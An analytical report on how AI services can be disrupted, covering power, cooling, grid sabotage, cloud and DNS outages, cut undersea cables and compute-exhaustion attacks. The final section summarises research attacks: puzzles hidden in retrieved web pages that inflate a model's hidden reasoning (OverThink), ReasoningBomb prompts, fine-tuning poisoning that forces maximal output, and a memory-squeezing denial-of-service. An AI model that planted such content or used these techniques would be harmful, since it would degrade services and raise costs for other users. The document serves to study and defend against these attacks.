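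OpenAI's text completions API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models, kept working, so the models were still running somewhere. ChatGPT failed because the power cut had disabled databases and other critical services in that region. OpenAI had copies of the databases elsewhere, but the cloud provider had to switch the whole region's databases over manually, which was slow because of OpenAI's size. The last services came back only after the provider had restored the original region. OpenAI promised to add its own software layer between its applications and databases so that it could switch faster.

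### From the grid to the chip

Large data centres usually draw power from the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the power among the buildings. Inside, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which supplies power during short interruptions. In the racks, each server's own power supply then converts it to the low-voltage direct current that chips need. Large operators typically build two such paths so that the servers keep running if one fails (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026, *Bit2Watt*).

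If the grid fails, the backups take over one after another. The times below are typical of the industry, and individual sites differ.

| Backup | How long it can carry the load |
|---|---|
| Capacitors in a server's power supply | hundredths of a second |
| Flywheel, in some UPS systems | about 10 to 30 seconds |
| Batteries, in most UPS systems | about 5 to 15 minutes, often less for batteries inside the rack |
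| Diesel generators | one to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |

The batteries only have to last until the generators start. If the generators don't start, the operator has a few minutes to move the work elsewhere or shut the machines down cleanly.

Fuel becomes the problem in a long blackout, especially at the largest AI sites. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 6 million litres a day, or 200 road tankers. At least one large cloud company has said that it does not back up the accelerators with generators or batteries at a site with a very reliable grid connection. Omitting this backup is a reasonable saving for training, which can resume from a checkpoint, but it is riskier for inference unless another site can take over the users.

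### Which part takes longest to replace?

Large transformers take a long time to obtain. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a power transformer, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025). Switchgear took 44 weeks. The wait for transformers had been only about 50 weeks in 2021, according to the consultancy's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

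The wait has since grown for at least one type. By early 2026, step-up transformers, which raise a power station's output to grid voltage, took more than 160 weeks to arrive, according to ColoradoBiz. PwC analysts put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, pv magazine (2026) reports. Data centres contribute to the shortage because they compete with utilities for the same factory slots.

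A utility can often restore power without waiting two years for a new transformer. It can send power by another route, install a spare, borrow one or repair the damaged unit. A data centre with two transformers may also be able to run on one, perhaps at reduced capacity. The site must then run without a reserve until the new transformer arrives. The wait matters most when an operator has lost several units of an unusual design and has no spares.

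### What on-site gas changes

Some AI companies build gas-fired power plants next to their data centres because getting a grid connection can take years. The effect on the site's reliability depends on whether the plant replaces the grid or supplements it.

Suppose, for illustration, the grid connection is available 99.95% of the time and the gas plant 98%. A site with only the grid would lose power for about 4 hours a year, and one with only the gas plant for about 7 days. If the site has both, and either can carry the full load, it loses power only when both are down, which is 0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001 of the time, or about 5 minutes a year. A gas-only site can improve on 98% by installing spare turbines.

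The 5-minute figure is also correct only if the grid and the gas plant fail independently, and they may not. Sites rarely store much gas, so a gas plant stops soon after its pipeline does. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas wells and processing plants froze or lost electricity, power stations ran short of gas, and the grid operator had to cut off power to millions of people. A data centre that used both the grid and a gas plant could have lost both that week. Diesel stored on site protects better against that kind of failure, but only for a few days.

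### How fast does a hall overheat?

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and a dense rack has very little around it to absorb that heat. If a liquid-cooling loop holds 200 litres of water per rack, warming that water by one degree Celsius takes about 840 kilojoules. A 100-kilowatt rack releases 100 kilojoules a second, so if the chillers stop, the water warms by a degree about every 8 seconds and uses up a 20-degree margin in less than three minutes. A traditional 10-kilowatt rack with the same amount of water would have almost half an hour.

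If the pumps stop as well, each chip has only the small amount of water in its cold plate and can overheat within seconds. Modern chips slow down and then switch themselves off before the heat destroys them, so the usual result is an outage with little permanent damage. A power cut can stop the cooling while batteries keep the servers running and producing heat, so some operators keep tanks of chilled water and put the pumps on battery backup too.

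The best-known recent cooling failure affected a financial exchange rather than an AI service. CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges from a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago. In November 2025, staff and contractors there did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a frost. This overloaded the cooling system and halted CME's markets for more than 10 hours, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

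CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME's email announcing the halt, which Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) quote, went out more than 16 hours later. CME reportedly had a backup site but did not switch to it because it expected a quick repair.

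Several cooling units failed together, according to a CyrusOne statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*. Spare chillers are little help if the same mistake disables them too. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reports that CyrusOne has since added more backup cooling. An AI company could move inference to another site more easily than an exchange can move a market, because a market's orders all have to meet in one place. But the operators of a dense AI hall would have much less time to decide what to do once the chillers stopped.

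### What grid sabotage has done

Attackers have damaged power grids several times in recent years, with very uneven results.

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Duration | Repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | almost none | 27 days to repair the substation | about $15 million |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | about 45,000 | up to four days | no reliable public figure |
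| Berlin, September 2025 | about 50,000 | about 60 hours | no reliable public figure |
| Berlin, January 2026 | about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | up to five days | no reliable public figure |

At Metcalf, attackers damaged 17 transformers, but the utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power around the substation. Moore County's grid had no comparable alternative route, and people were without power for days. The repairs at Metcalf took 27 days, which shows that repairing a transformer can be far quicker than ordering a new one.

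A power outage in Berlin in September 2025 lasted around 60 hours and caused major damage in the Adlershof technology park, Energy Chronicle (2025) reports. The grid operator reconnected almost half of the customers on the first day, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *2. Update* (2025). An anonymous letter named the park as the target. The letter denounced militarisation and capitalism, according to *What we know about the suspected arson that left thousands without power* (2025), which does not list AI among its complaints.

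In the letter about the January attack, a group calling itself the Volcano Group said it was targeting the fossil-fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. The group also called on others to sabotage data centres and the chip industry. The Star's *Berlin power grid attack caused by 'extreme leftists', officials say* (2026) reports that the security authorities judged the letter authentic. The police had detained no suspects when OSW, a Polish research institute, wrote about the case.

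No public account seems to name a data centre that lost service in any of the four attacks. This is consistent with the sites having generators, but it is weak evidence because a small operator's outage might not have made the news. A well-stocked site can run for about sixty hours without a fuel delivery, but not for five days. A site without generators would stop when it lost power, as Tesla's car factory near Berlin did in March 2024, when a fire at a power pylon halted production for almost a week, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*.

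### When data centres leave the grid together

Data centres can also endanger the grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a part failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup power almost at once. NERC's *Incident Review* reconstructs what happened. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid.)

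Automatic equipment tried several times to put the damaged line back into service. Each attempt caused another short circuit, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared every short circuit correctly. But many data centres had a control that counted dips. After three dips within a minute, it moved the site to backup power and left it there until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

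The control kept each data centre's servers running, as its owner wanted, but the grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more generation than demand. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage reached 7% above its nominal level before operators brought it down. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the event involved 60 data centres. Its headline suggests more danger than NERC found, since NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level.

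A much larger disconnection followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, and it removed almost 4% of the system's demand. The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which triggered a second wave of 1,099 megawatts. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the standards allow, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

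The second wave is the most worrying detail, because each disconnection made the next more likely. If a larger loss pushed frequency or voltage high enough, power stations would disconnect to protect their equipment, and the surplus of power could become a shortage. Nothing close to that happened in 2024 or 2026. But the data centres that switched to generators temporarily lost their strongest source of power, and a regional blackout would have left all of them dependent on diesel.

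Changing settings may solve much of the problem, since a UPS with batteries can power the servers through a brief dip and then switch back to the grid automatically. Owners may hesitate because they want to protect expensive equipment, and the grid's stability is mostly others' responsibility. NERC has therefore moved from advice towards rules. In May 2026, it issued an alert with seven essential actions for grid companies because it found that they generally lacked sufficient procedures for such loads (NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026)).

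On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year (National Law Review, 2026, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*). The draft covers sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

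The first phase of NERC's standards was not due to set a minimum level of disturbance that data centres must withstand without disconnecting from the grid, which is the rule that would have mattered most in July. PJM expected NERC to add it in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM's own November filing contains such provisions for its region.

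### Could a customer destabilise the grid with rented GPUs?

Ji and colleagues at Zhejiang University claim that a loss of power can stop an AI service. In their scenario, an attacker rents GPUs from a cloud provider, rather than breaking in, and alternates between heavy and light work so quickly that the power draw swings thousands of times a second. The swings disturb the local grid, and protective equipment may then shut down the GPUs.

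The main result comes from a simulation of a small local grid with a one-megawatt load, about a quarter of it GPUs. Ji and colleagues assumed up to 1,000 GPUs, all switching in perfect step. The simulated grid became unstable when 90% of its power came from sources such as solar panels, which connect through electronics and have little physical inertia. Current distortion reached 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%. This distortion makes the total current only about 10% larger than the main wave, because the unwanted components combine with the main wave as squares (√(1 + 0.468²) ≈ 1.10). Ji and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they interpret it as nearly half the current doing no useful work.

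The simulated swing may also be too large. In the published formula, the GPUs' power varies between -150 and 250 kilowatts, but a GPU cannot feed power back into the grid. The formula may contain a misprint.

Ji and colleagues tested the attack on real hardware at a much smaller scale, using six GPUs in three workstations on a test grid of about 8 kilowatts. Simulated solar panels supplied roughly 40% of the power. The servers' own power supplies absorbed much of the fast swing, but some of the disturbance reappeared at lower frequencies in the UPS, where the ripple in the internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. The test supports the claim that software can disturb a nearby UPS, but the instability and the blackouts appeared only in simulations.

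To scale the attack from six GPUs to a real grid, an attacker would have to get many GPUs behind the same electrical connection and keep them synchronised to within a small fraction of a millisecond. In Ji and colleagues' model, timing errors of 100 microseconds reduce the swing by about a fifth. A large data centre would also make the attack harder because it has thousands of power supplies between its chips and the grid, serves other customers whose work doesn't follow the same rhythm, and usually connects to a much stronger network than the simulated one.

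In their most alarming result, a 2% disturbance blacks out 81% of the load on a model of the European grid. Europe's grid carries roughly 300 gigawatts, so 2% is about 6 gigawatts, or six times the electricity used for computing at the largest AI site Epoch AI tracks. Renting 1,000 GPUs for an hour would cost about $400 to $3,000 at the prices Ji and colleagues quote. An attempt on a small grid could therefore be cheap, but nobody has shown it would succeed.

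Slower power swings from legitimate workloads are the better-established danger. The chips in a synchronous training run compute and pause together, so their total power draw rises and falls sharply. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that such swings can "cause physical damage" to grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. Batteries and capacitors at the site can smooth both kinds of swing. To defend against a deliberate attack, Ji and colleagues also recommend watching for suspiciously synchronised workloads. They found that sensors on the power lines detect their attack much better than the coarse power readings that data centres routinely collect.

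## Can one network or cloud fault stop an AI service?

One network or cloud fault can stop an AI service for hours while all its accelerators keep working. On 25 July 2026, a single configuration update disrupted logins to ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI reports that the update cut off an internal service from the user data it needed. Engineers reversed the update after 51 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process reinstall it, and some users lost access for another 34 minutes.

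### What sits in front of the data centres

Large AI services usually rely on four kinds of shared service, whichever data centre handles the request.

| Shared service | What stops without it |
|---|---|
| Name lookup (DNS, the domain name system) | new connections, once devices' stored addresses expire |
| Delivery network | nearly every request that goes through it |
| Login system | new sessions, and often requests from other companies' software |
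| Control plane | repairs, changes and growth; running machines often carry on |

Copies of a model in several places don't help when a network or cloud fault stops requests from reaching the load balancer. The load balancer can send a request to a healthy copy only after the request has arrived.

On 10 February 2026, Amazon's delivery network, CloudFront, began returning errors for some domain name lookups, saying that the name did not exist. IsDown's *AWS CloudFront Outage (Feb 2026)* lists Claude among more than 20 affected platforms and puts the acute phase at about an hour. Traffic can also be misrouted after it reaches the service. In July, a routing change at OpenAI sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it for about 40 minutes.

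A control-plane failure does more damage if running machines need the control plane to keep working. On 30 September 2026, a surge of postponed software updates overwhelmed the control planes for Azure's network gateways in 33 regions. Some gateways restarted, could not fetch their configuration and lost their connections. After about 30 minutes, they loaded the last working configuration from their own storage and reconnected, according to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history*. The control planes did not recover until 2:15 the next morning, more than three and a half hours after the gateways.

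Some faults affect only one region, and a copy of the service in another region does help with those. A day earlier, Microsoft had updated an internal service in its Sweden Central region at peak time, which emptied the service's caches, its temporary stores of recently used data. Traffic to the system that looks up customers' accounts rose to about 20 times its normal level. An automatic health check then restarted machines that couldn't reach their database, although the database was healthy, and each restart left more work for the other machines. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, failed intermittently in the region for almost six hours. Customers using the version that spreads requests over several regions should have fared better, but Microsoft doesn't report whether they did.

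### AWS, 20 October 2025: an empty address record

The AWS outage began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when it was morning in Europe. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

Software finds DynamoDB through a DNS record that lists the addresses of its load balancers. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, publish it. The three copies run in separate availability zones, so that AWS can still update the record if a zone fails. That night they got in each other's way:

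1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the published one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and another Enactor published one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor published its old list over the newer one, because it did not repeat its check.
4. The other Enactor, which was clearing out old lists, deleted the one that had just gone live. This emptied the record.

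The deletion also prevented every Enactor from publishing a correction, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The fault required two Enactors to be working at once, so the redundancy that protected AWS against the loss of a zone also made this failure possible.

Engineers found the fault within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but by then other systems were failing. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, short-term registrations that each server must renew every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, and when the database came back, so many servers tried to renew at once that their attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work, restarted the management machines and had all the leases back by 5:28 a.m.

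AWS could then start new virtual servers, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Health checks failed on machines that were working, so load balancers took them out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. The event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, and the empty DNS record accounted for less than a fifth of that.

For about an hour and a half, some customers also couldn't sign in to AWS's management console in regions outside Virginia, which may have stopped them from moving their work. Customers who kept a synchronised copy of their DynamoDB tables in another region could still use that copy.

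AWS doesn't name the customers that went down, but the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, said that day that an AWS problem had taken its service offline. The messenger Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, so a model loaded onto them could in principle have kept answering requests. A service would still have failed if it relied on DynamoDB to look up accounts or needed new servers to handle the morning's traffic.

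### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025: one file on every machine

Cloudflare runs a delivery network that many websites use. To filter out bots, its software scores each request with a machine-learning model. The model reads a file listing the features (traits) it uses to spot bots, and a database query rebuilds that file every five minutes.

At 11:05 UTC, as Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query could now see some tables twice and wrote duplicate rows into the file. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of falling back on the previous file. (Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its numbers don't quite fit together.)

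Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network within minutes because bots change tactics quickly. By 11:28, users were seeing error pages. They could still connect to Cloudflare, but its servers were returning errors, according to outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025).

At first, engineers suspected a traffic flood. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The remaining systems returned to normal at 17:06.

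*Post-Mortem*, from projectfixes1.pages.dev, lists ChatGPT among the services that people couldn't reach, and news reports at the time also listed Claude. More data centres would not have helped with requests that failed at Cloudflare. Switching to another route was difficult because Cloudflare's login page relied on Turnstile, its test of whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed too. Most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the dashboard where they would have changed their settings.

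IncidentHub's *The July 2026 AWS CloudFront Outage* compares this outage with one at Azure on 29 October 2025, when a faulty configuration change also spread worldwide. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 likewise began with a bad file that went to millions of computers at once. Operators can contain such mistakes by updating a few machines first, but this delays protection when a company has to block a new attack within minutes.

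### OpenAI, 23 July 2026: a rollback that needed the broken link

In 2026, an outage disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API for some users for 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI blames network maintenance at an infrastructure provider it doesn't name. The provider was almost certainly Microsoft, because Azure's West US region lost its outside connections at the same time, 7:44 a.m. Pacific, after the same kind of error.

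Microsoft was preparing to repair an optical device, part of the equipment that carries traffic between a data centre and the wider network. A bug expanded the job to every such device at that data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that one of two redundant paths would stay open, but it evaluated each device separately and did not account for all of them going offline at once. Microsoft had not designed the check for requests covering a whole data centre, according to the review quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026).

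The automatic rollback then failed because it needed the connection that the maintenance had just cut. Physical links still looked healthy, and engineers didn't connect the repair with the outage because the repair had never gone ahead. They began to reverse the change only after three hours. Barua reports in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* that work that stayed inside the region carried on normally, so the machines were running but nobody outside could reach them.

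OpenAI began moving traffic to other regions after about an hour, but the disruption continued, partly because some of its services depended on others across the broken links. Connectivity returned at about 11:26 a.m., but the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods then started dropping legitimate traffic in additional regions. OpenAI doesn't say what triggered them, but rerouted traffic and repeated attempts to reconnect probably looked like an attack. OpenAI recovered fully at 2:26 p.m., an hour and three-quarters after the time Barua gives for the recovery of Microsoft's own services.

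OpenAI had other regions, but the failure of one affected users for most of a working day. Its planned improvements include wider failover between regions and more drills for losing one. OpenAI does not disclose what share of requests failed, so the outage may have been much milder than its length suggests.

When a chatbot fails, its users can switch to a rival only if the rival is still working. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all disrupted for the same 93 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI in Memphis, and Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, so they may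 well have shared a cause, though neither company has confirmed this. ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later and could have been a coincidence.

### Could an attacker cause the same fault?

These accidents prove that the dependencies exist, but not that an outsider could exploit them cheaply. In every case, staff or automated systems with permission to alter the network made the harmful change. An outsider would first have to obtain that permission or find a flaw they could trigger without it.

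The AWS fault would have been particularly hard to cause deliberately. It required one program to run slowly at a specific moment, and AWS didn't know the flaw existed. Such a fault is also hard to exploit twice. After the outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

In other ways, an attack could be worse than an accident. An intruder with the right access could attack at the busiest hour and obstruct the repair, whereas the July rollback failed by bad luck. The durations above are therefore a poor guide to how long a deliberate outage would last.

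The possible damage is large. On 12 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, disrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot for more than 12 hours. Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, estimated the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. But the cost ratio of a deliberate outage would also depend on how much an attempt costs and how likely it is to succeed, and this accident provides no evidence about either.

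The outages recorded this year don't include an example of such an attack either. Financial Express cites one tracker's count of 18 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's biggest cloud outages mostly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. This is some evidence that attacks of this kind are difficult, but capable attackers may have preferred to steal data or save their access for a war.

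AI may be making both accidents and attacks more likely. Frontier models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months, and administrators have to install fixes faster, with less time to test them. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of November outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and several other organisations. Clayton said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before.

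Clayton's explanation is plausible but doesn't obviously fit the individual cases. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, and the aviation agency had a router problem. An attacker could use the same models to look for flaws, which might make an attack cheaper to prepare, but none of the outages in this section is evidence that this has happened.

### Why a cut cable usually means delay

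Undersea cables carry around 99% of international internet traffic, and a ship can break one with its anchor. But networks normally have several routes to the same place, so when one fails, routers send the data over another.

In September 2025, breaks in several Red Sea cables slowed the internet in parts of Asia and the Middle East. The monitoring group NetBlocks identified failures in two cable systems near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait reported that a third cable had been cut. Microsoft warned of longer delays for traffic through the Middle East but said other traffic was unaffected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Undersea cables cut in the Red Sea, disrupting internet access in Asia* (2025). Repairs can take weeks because a ship has to find the damage and position itself over it. The cause was unknown at first, but the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body,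 later said it was probably commercial shipping.

The extra distance hardly matters to someone using a chatbot. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a detour of 10,000 kilometres adds 50 milliseconds each way, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to finish an answer. The delay has more effect on voice conversations and on AI agents that exchange many messages with a distant server.

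Congestion is a bigger problem. Suppose a country has five equal cables, each 60% full. If two fail, the other three have just enough capacity for all the traffic. If a third fails, a third of the traffic no longer fits. Everything then slows down or times out, including requests to an AI service that need little capacity. Rerouting fails when every route runs through the same damaged passage.

The Gulf comes closest to this. In October 2026, two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables there if the United States and Israel bombed it again. One said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. Even without further attacks, repair ships in a war zone would face higher insurance costs and permit delays, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*.

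Less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf, so damage to the cables there would have little effect on most of the world but a noticeable one on countries inside the Gulf. Six cables run through the strait, and Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend on them entirely for internet connections, according to LB.ua's *Повязані з Іраном судна кружляли над підводними кабелями* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. "Entirely" is probably too strong, since Iraq also has fibre links over land to Turkey, but land routes may not have room for everything the cables carry. The UAE has more options because it also has a coast outside the strait.

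Four ships linked to Iran lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman in October, according to the maritime intelligence company Windward, which thought they might be mapping the routes or laying explosives. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at the British think tank RUSI, said in Ynet's *ספינות הקשורות לאיראן עקבו אחר כבלי תקשורת במפרץ* that it could be a coincidence or an attempt to show what Iran could do in a war. None of the reports describes an attack on the cables.

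Sabotaging cables with an anchor is cheap, but the people who do it can go to prison. LB.ua reports that a Finnish court sentenced a Russian captain to three and a half years for sabotaging two cables between Finland and Estonia, and a crew member to two years and ten months. Iran might not care about such penalties in a war, though it would have to expect retaliation.

If a Gulf country lost its outside connections, a data centre there could keep serving local users if its DNS, login system and control plane also worked locally. A model hosted in Qatar would fail even for local users if its account database were in Virginia.

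## Can requests alone exhaust a deployed model?

A flood of ordinary traffic can disrupt even a large AI service, and probably disrupted ChatGPT in November 2023. A newer kind of attack uses far fewer requests, each designed to take a lot of computation to answer, and may require only an ordinary account. Researchers have exhausted small test servers this way, but nobody has publicly shown that it can slow a large commercial service for its other users.

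### Why a short question can be expensive

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can read a whole question in one pass, but it writes the answer one token at a time, with a new pass for each. The amount of computation therefore depends mostly on the length of the answer, and a ten-word question can produce a very long answer.

Reasoning models add to this because they write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. These steps can run to thousands of tokens even without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models kept repeating the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary fact.

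Each open request also takes up accelerator memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far and keeps them until the answer is finished. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the memory per token as:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The middle terms describe the model's internal dimensions. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the formula gives 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token. A 500-token answer needs about 74 megabytes, and a 20,000-token answer needs about 2.9 gigabytes. A GPU with 48 gigabytes has roughly 25 left after loading this model, enough for about 340 short answers at once but only 8 long ones.

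### Who pays for a long answer?

Google charged $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, according to Li, Wang and colleagues' *ThinkTrap* (2025). At that price, a 500-token answer costs half a cent and a 20,000-token answer costs 20 cents.

If the caller pays per token, the caller pays for the increase. An attacker who used up $1 million worth of computing would get a bill for $1 million, and the provider would earn its usual margin. The attack would make financial sense only if it also delayed other customers, or if the attacker was using a stolen account.

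A free or flat-rate service bears the cost itself. At list prices, which are higher than the provider's own costs, a hundred answers at 20 cents each use up a $20 monthly subscription. Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much. At ten requests a minute, a limit that Li and colleagues call typical, one account could consume $2 of output a minute, or $2,880 a day. A limit of 100,000 tokens a day would reduce that to $1, but it would also stop an honest user after five long answers.

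### How much longer can an attacker make the answers?

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs that take a neural network far more time and energy to process than other inputs of the same size, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains. Sponge examples raised energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models whose internals the researchers could see, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026). On a commercial translation service, a single sponge example took several seconds to process instead of about a millisecond.

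Later researchers tampered with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a customer's own examples. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a handful of malicious examples made fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini write as many as 16,384 tokens, their maximum output. The attack affected only those customised copies, so it could not have spread to everyone using ChatGPT.

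Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid time-consuming puzzles in material that AI applications look up, such as web pages and code. When a user asked an ordinary question, the model also worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, but usually still gave a correct answer. The application's developer pays for the extra tokens, and the attacker doesn't have to send any requests.

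Researchers tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 questions from each of two factual question sets and 150 multi-step problems. The number of reasoning tokens rose by up to 13 times on one factual set, 46 times on the other, and 12 times on the multi-step problems. In one example, answering a question about the first human landing on Mars took 10,624 tokens instead of 384. At $10 per million tokens, the price of the answer rose from about 0.4 cents to about 11 cents.

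Coding agents were also vulnerable. Kumar and colleagues give the largest increase as 17 times in their summary but 12.7 times in the main text. To do much damage, an attacker would need to plant the puzzles in material that many applications read. The version of the attack that works on any page is also the easiest to filter out.

In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that trigger very long reasoning. They sent the puzzles directly to seven open models and three commercial ones. The table shows the average number of tokens the commercial models wrote.

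| Model | Simple factual questions | Competition maths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |

The attack produced far longer answers than simple questions did, but they were only about two to three times as long as answers to competition maths problems. This similarity makes the attack hard to detect. On one open model, a pair of automatic filters caught 1.6% of the malicious requests and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the maths problems.

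The results also vary widely by model and setting. Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on OpenAI's o1 for comparison and reported an increase of only 12%.

### When do heavy requests delay everyone else?

Servers process many requests together in a batch, because an accelerator can compute the next token for a dozen answers in little more time than for one. In older systems, a batch ended only when its longest answer was complete, so one long answer could hold up all the others. Modern servers use continuous batching, which lets a waiting request replace a finished answer after any token. A 20,000-token answer occupies one place in the batch for a long time, while new requests continue to fill the other places as they become free.

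Wang and colleagues found that this protects other users surprisingly well. They ran Qwen3-8B on a single GPU with a batch size of 16 and made 50 to 75% of the requests malicious. Ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

They also derived an upper limit on the average extra wait for the first token, equal to the time the server takes to read the attacker's prompt divided by the batch size. If reading takes 160 milliseconds and the batch size is 16, the limit is 10 milliseconds, however long the answer is. The limit holds only while the server has spare memory and is not close to full load.

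Once memory runs out, a few heavy requests can delay everyone. Many servers admit requests in the order they arrive, so if the first one in the queue doesn't fit in memory, smaller ones behind it wait too. The server may also remove a half-finished answer from memory and repeat some of the work later.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that keeps a server in this state. On a single GPU, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with Google's Gemma3-12B. Each run would have cost the attacker less than a dollar in token charges.

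This is the strongest evidence that cheap requests can hurt other users, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The server ran on default settings with no memory quota per customer, and the attacker had practised on a matching system. When eight GPUs served the model together, the same attack no longer worked. The researchers did not scale it up to match, so a larger and more expensive attack might have succeeded. A big commercial service has many such groups of GPUs, and an outsider cannot normally choose which one handles a request.

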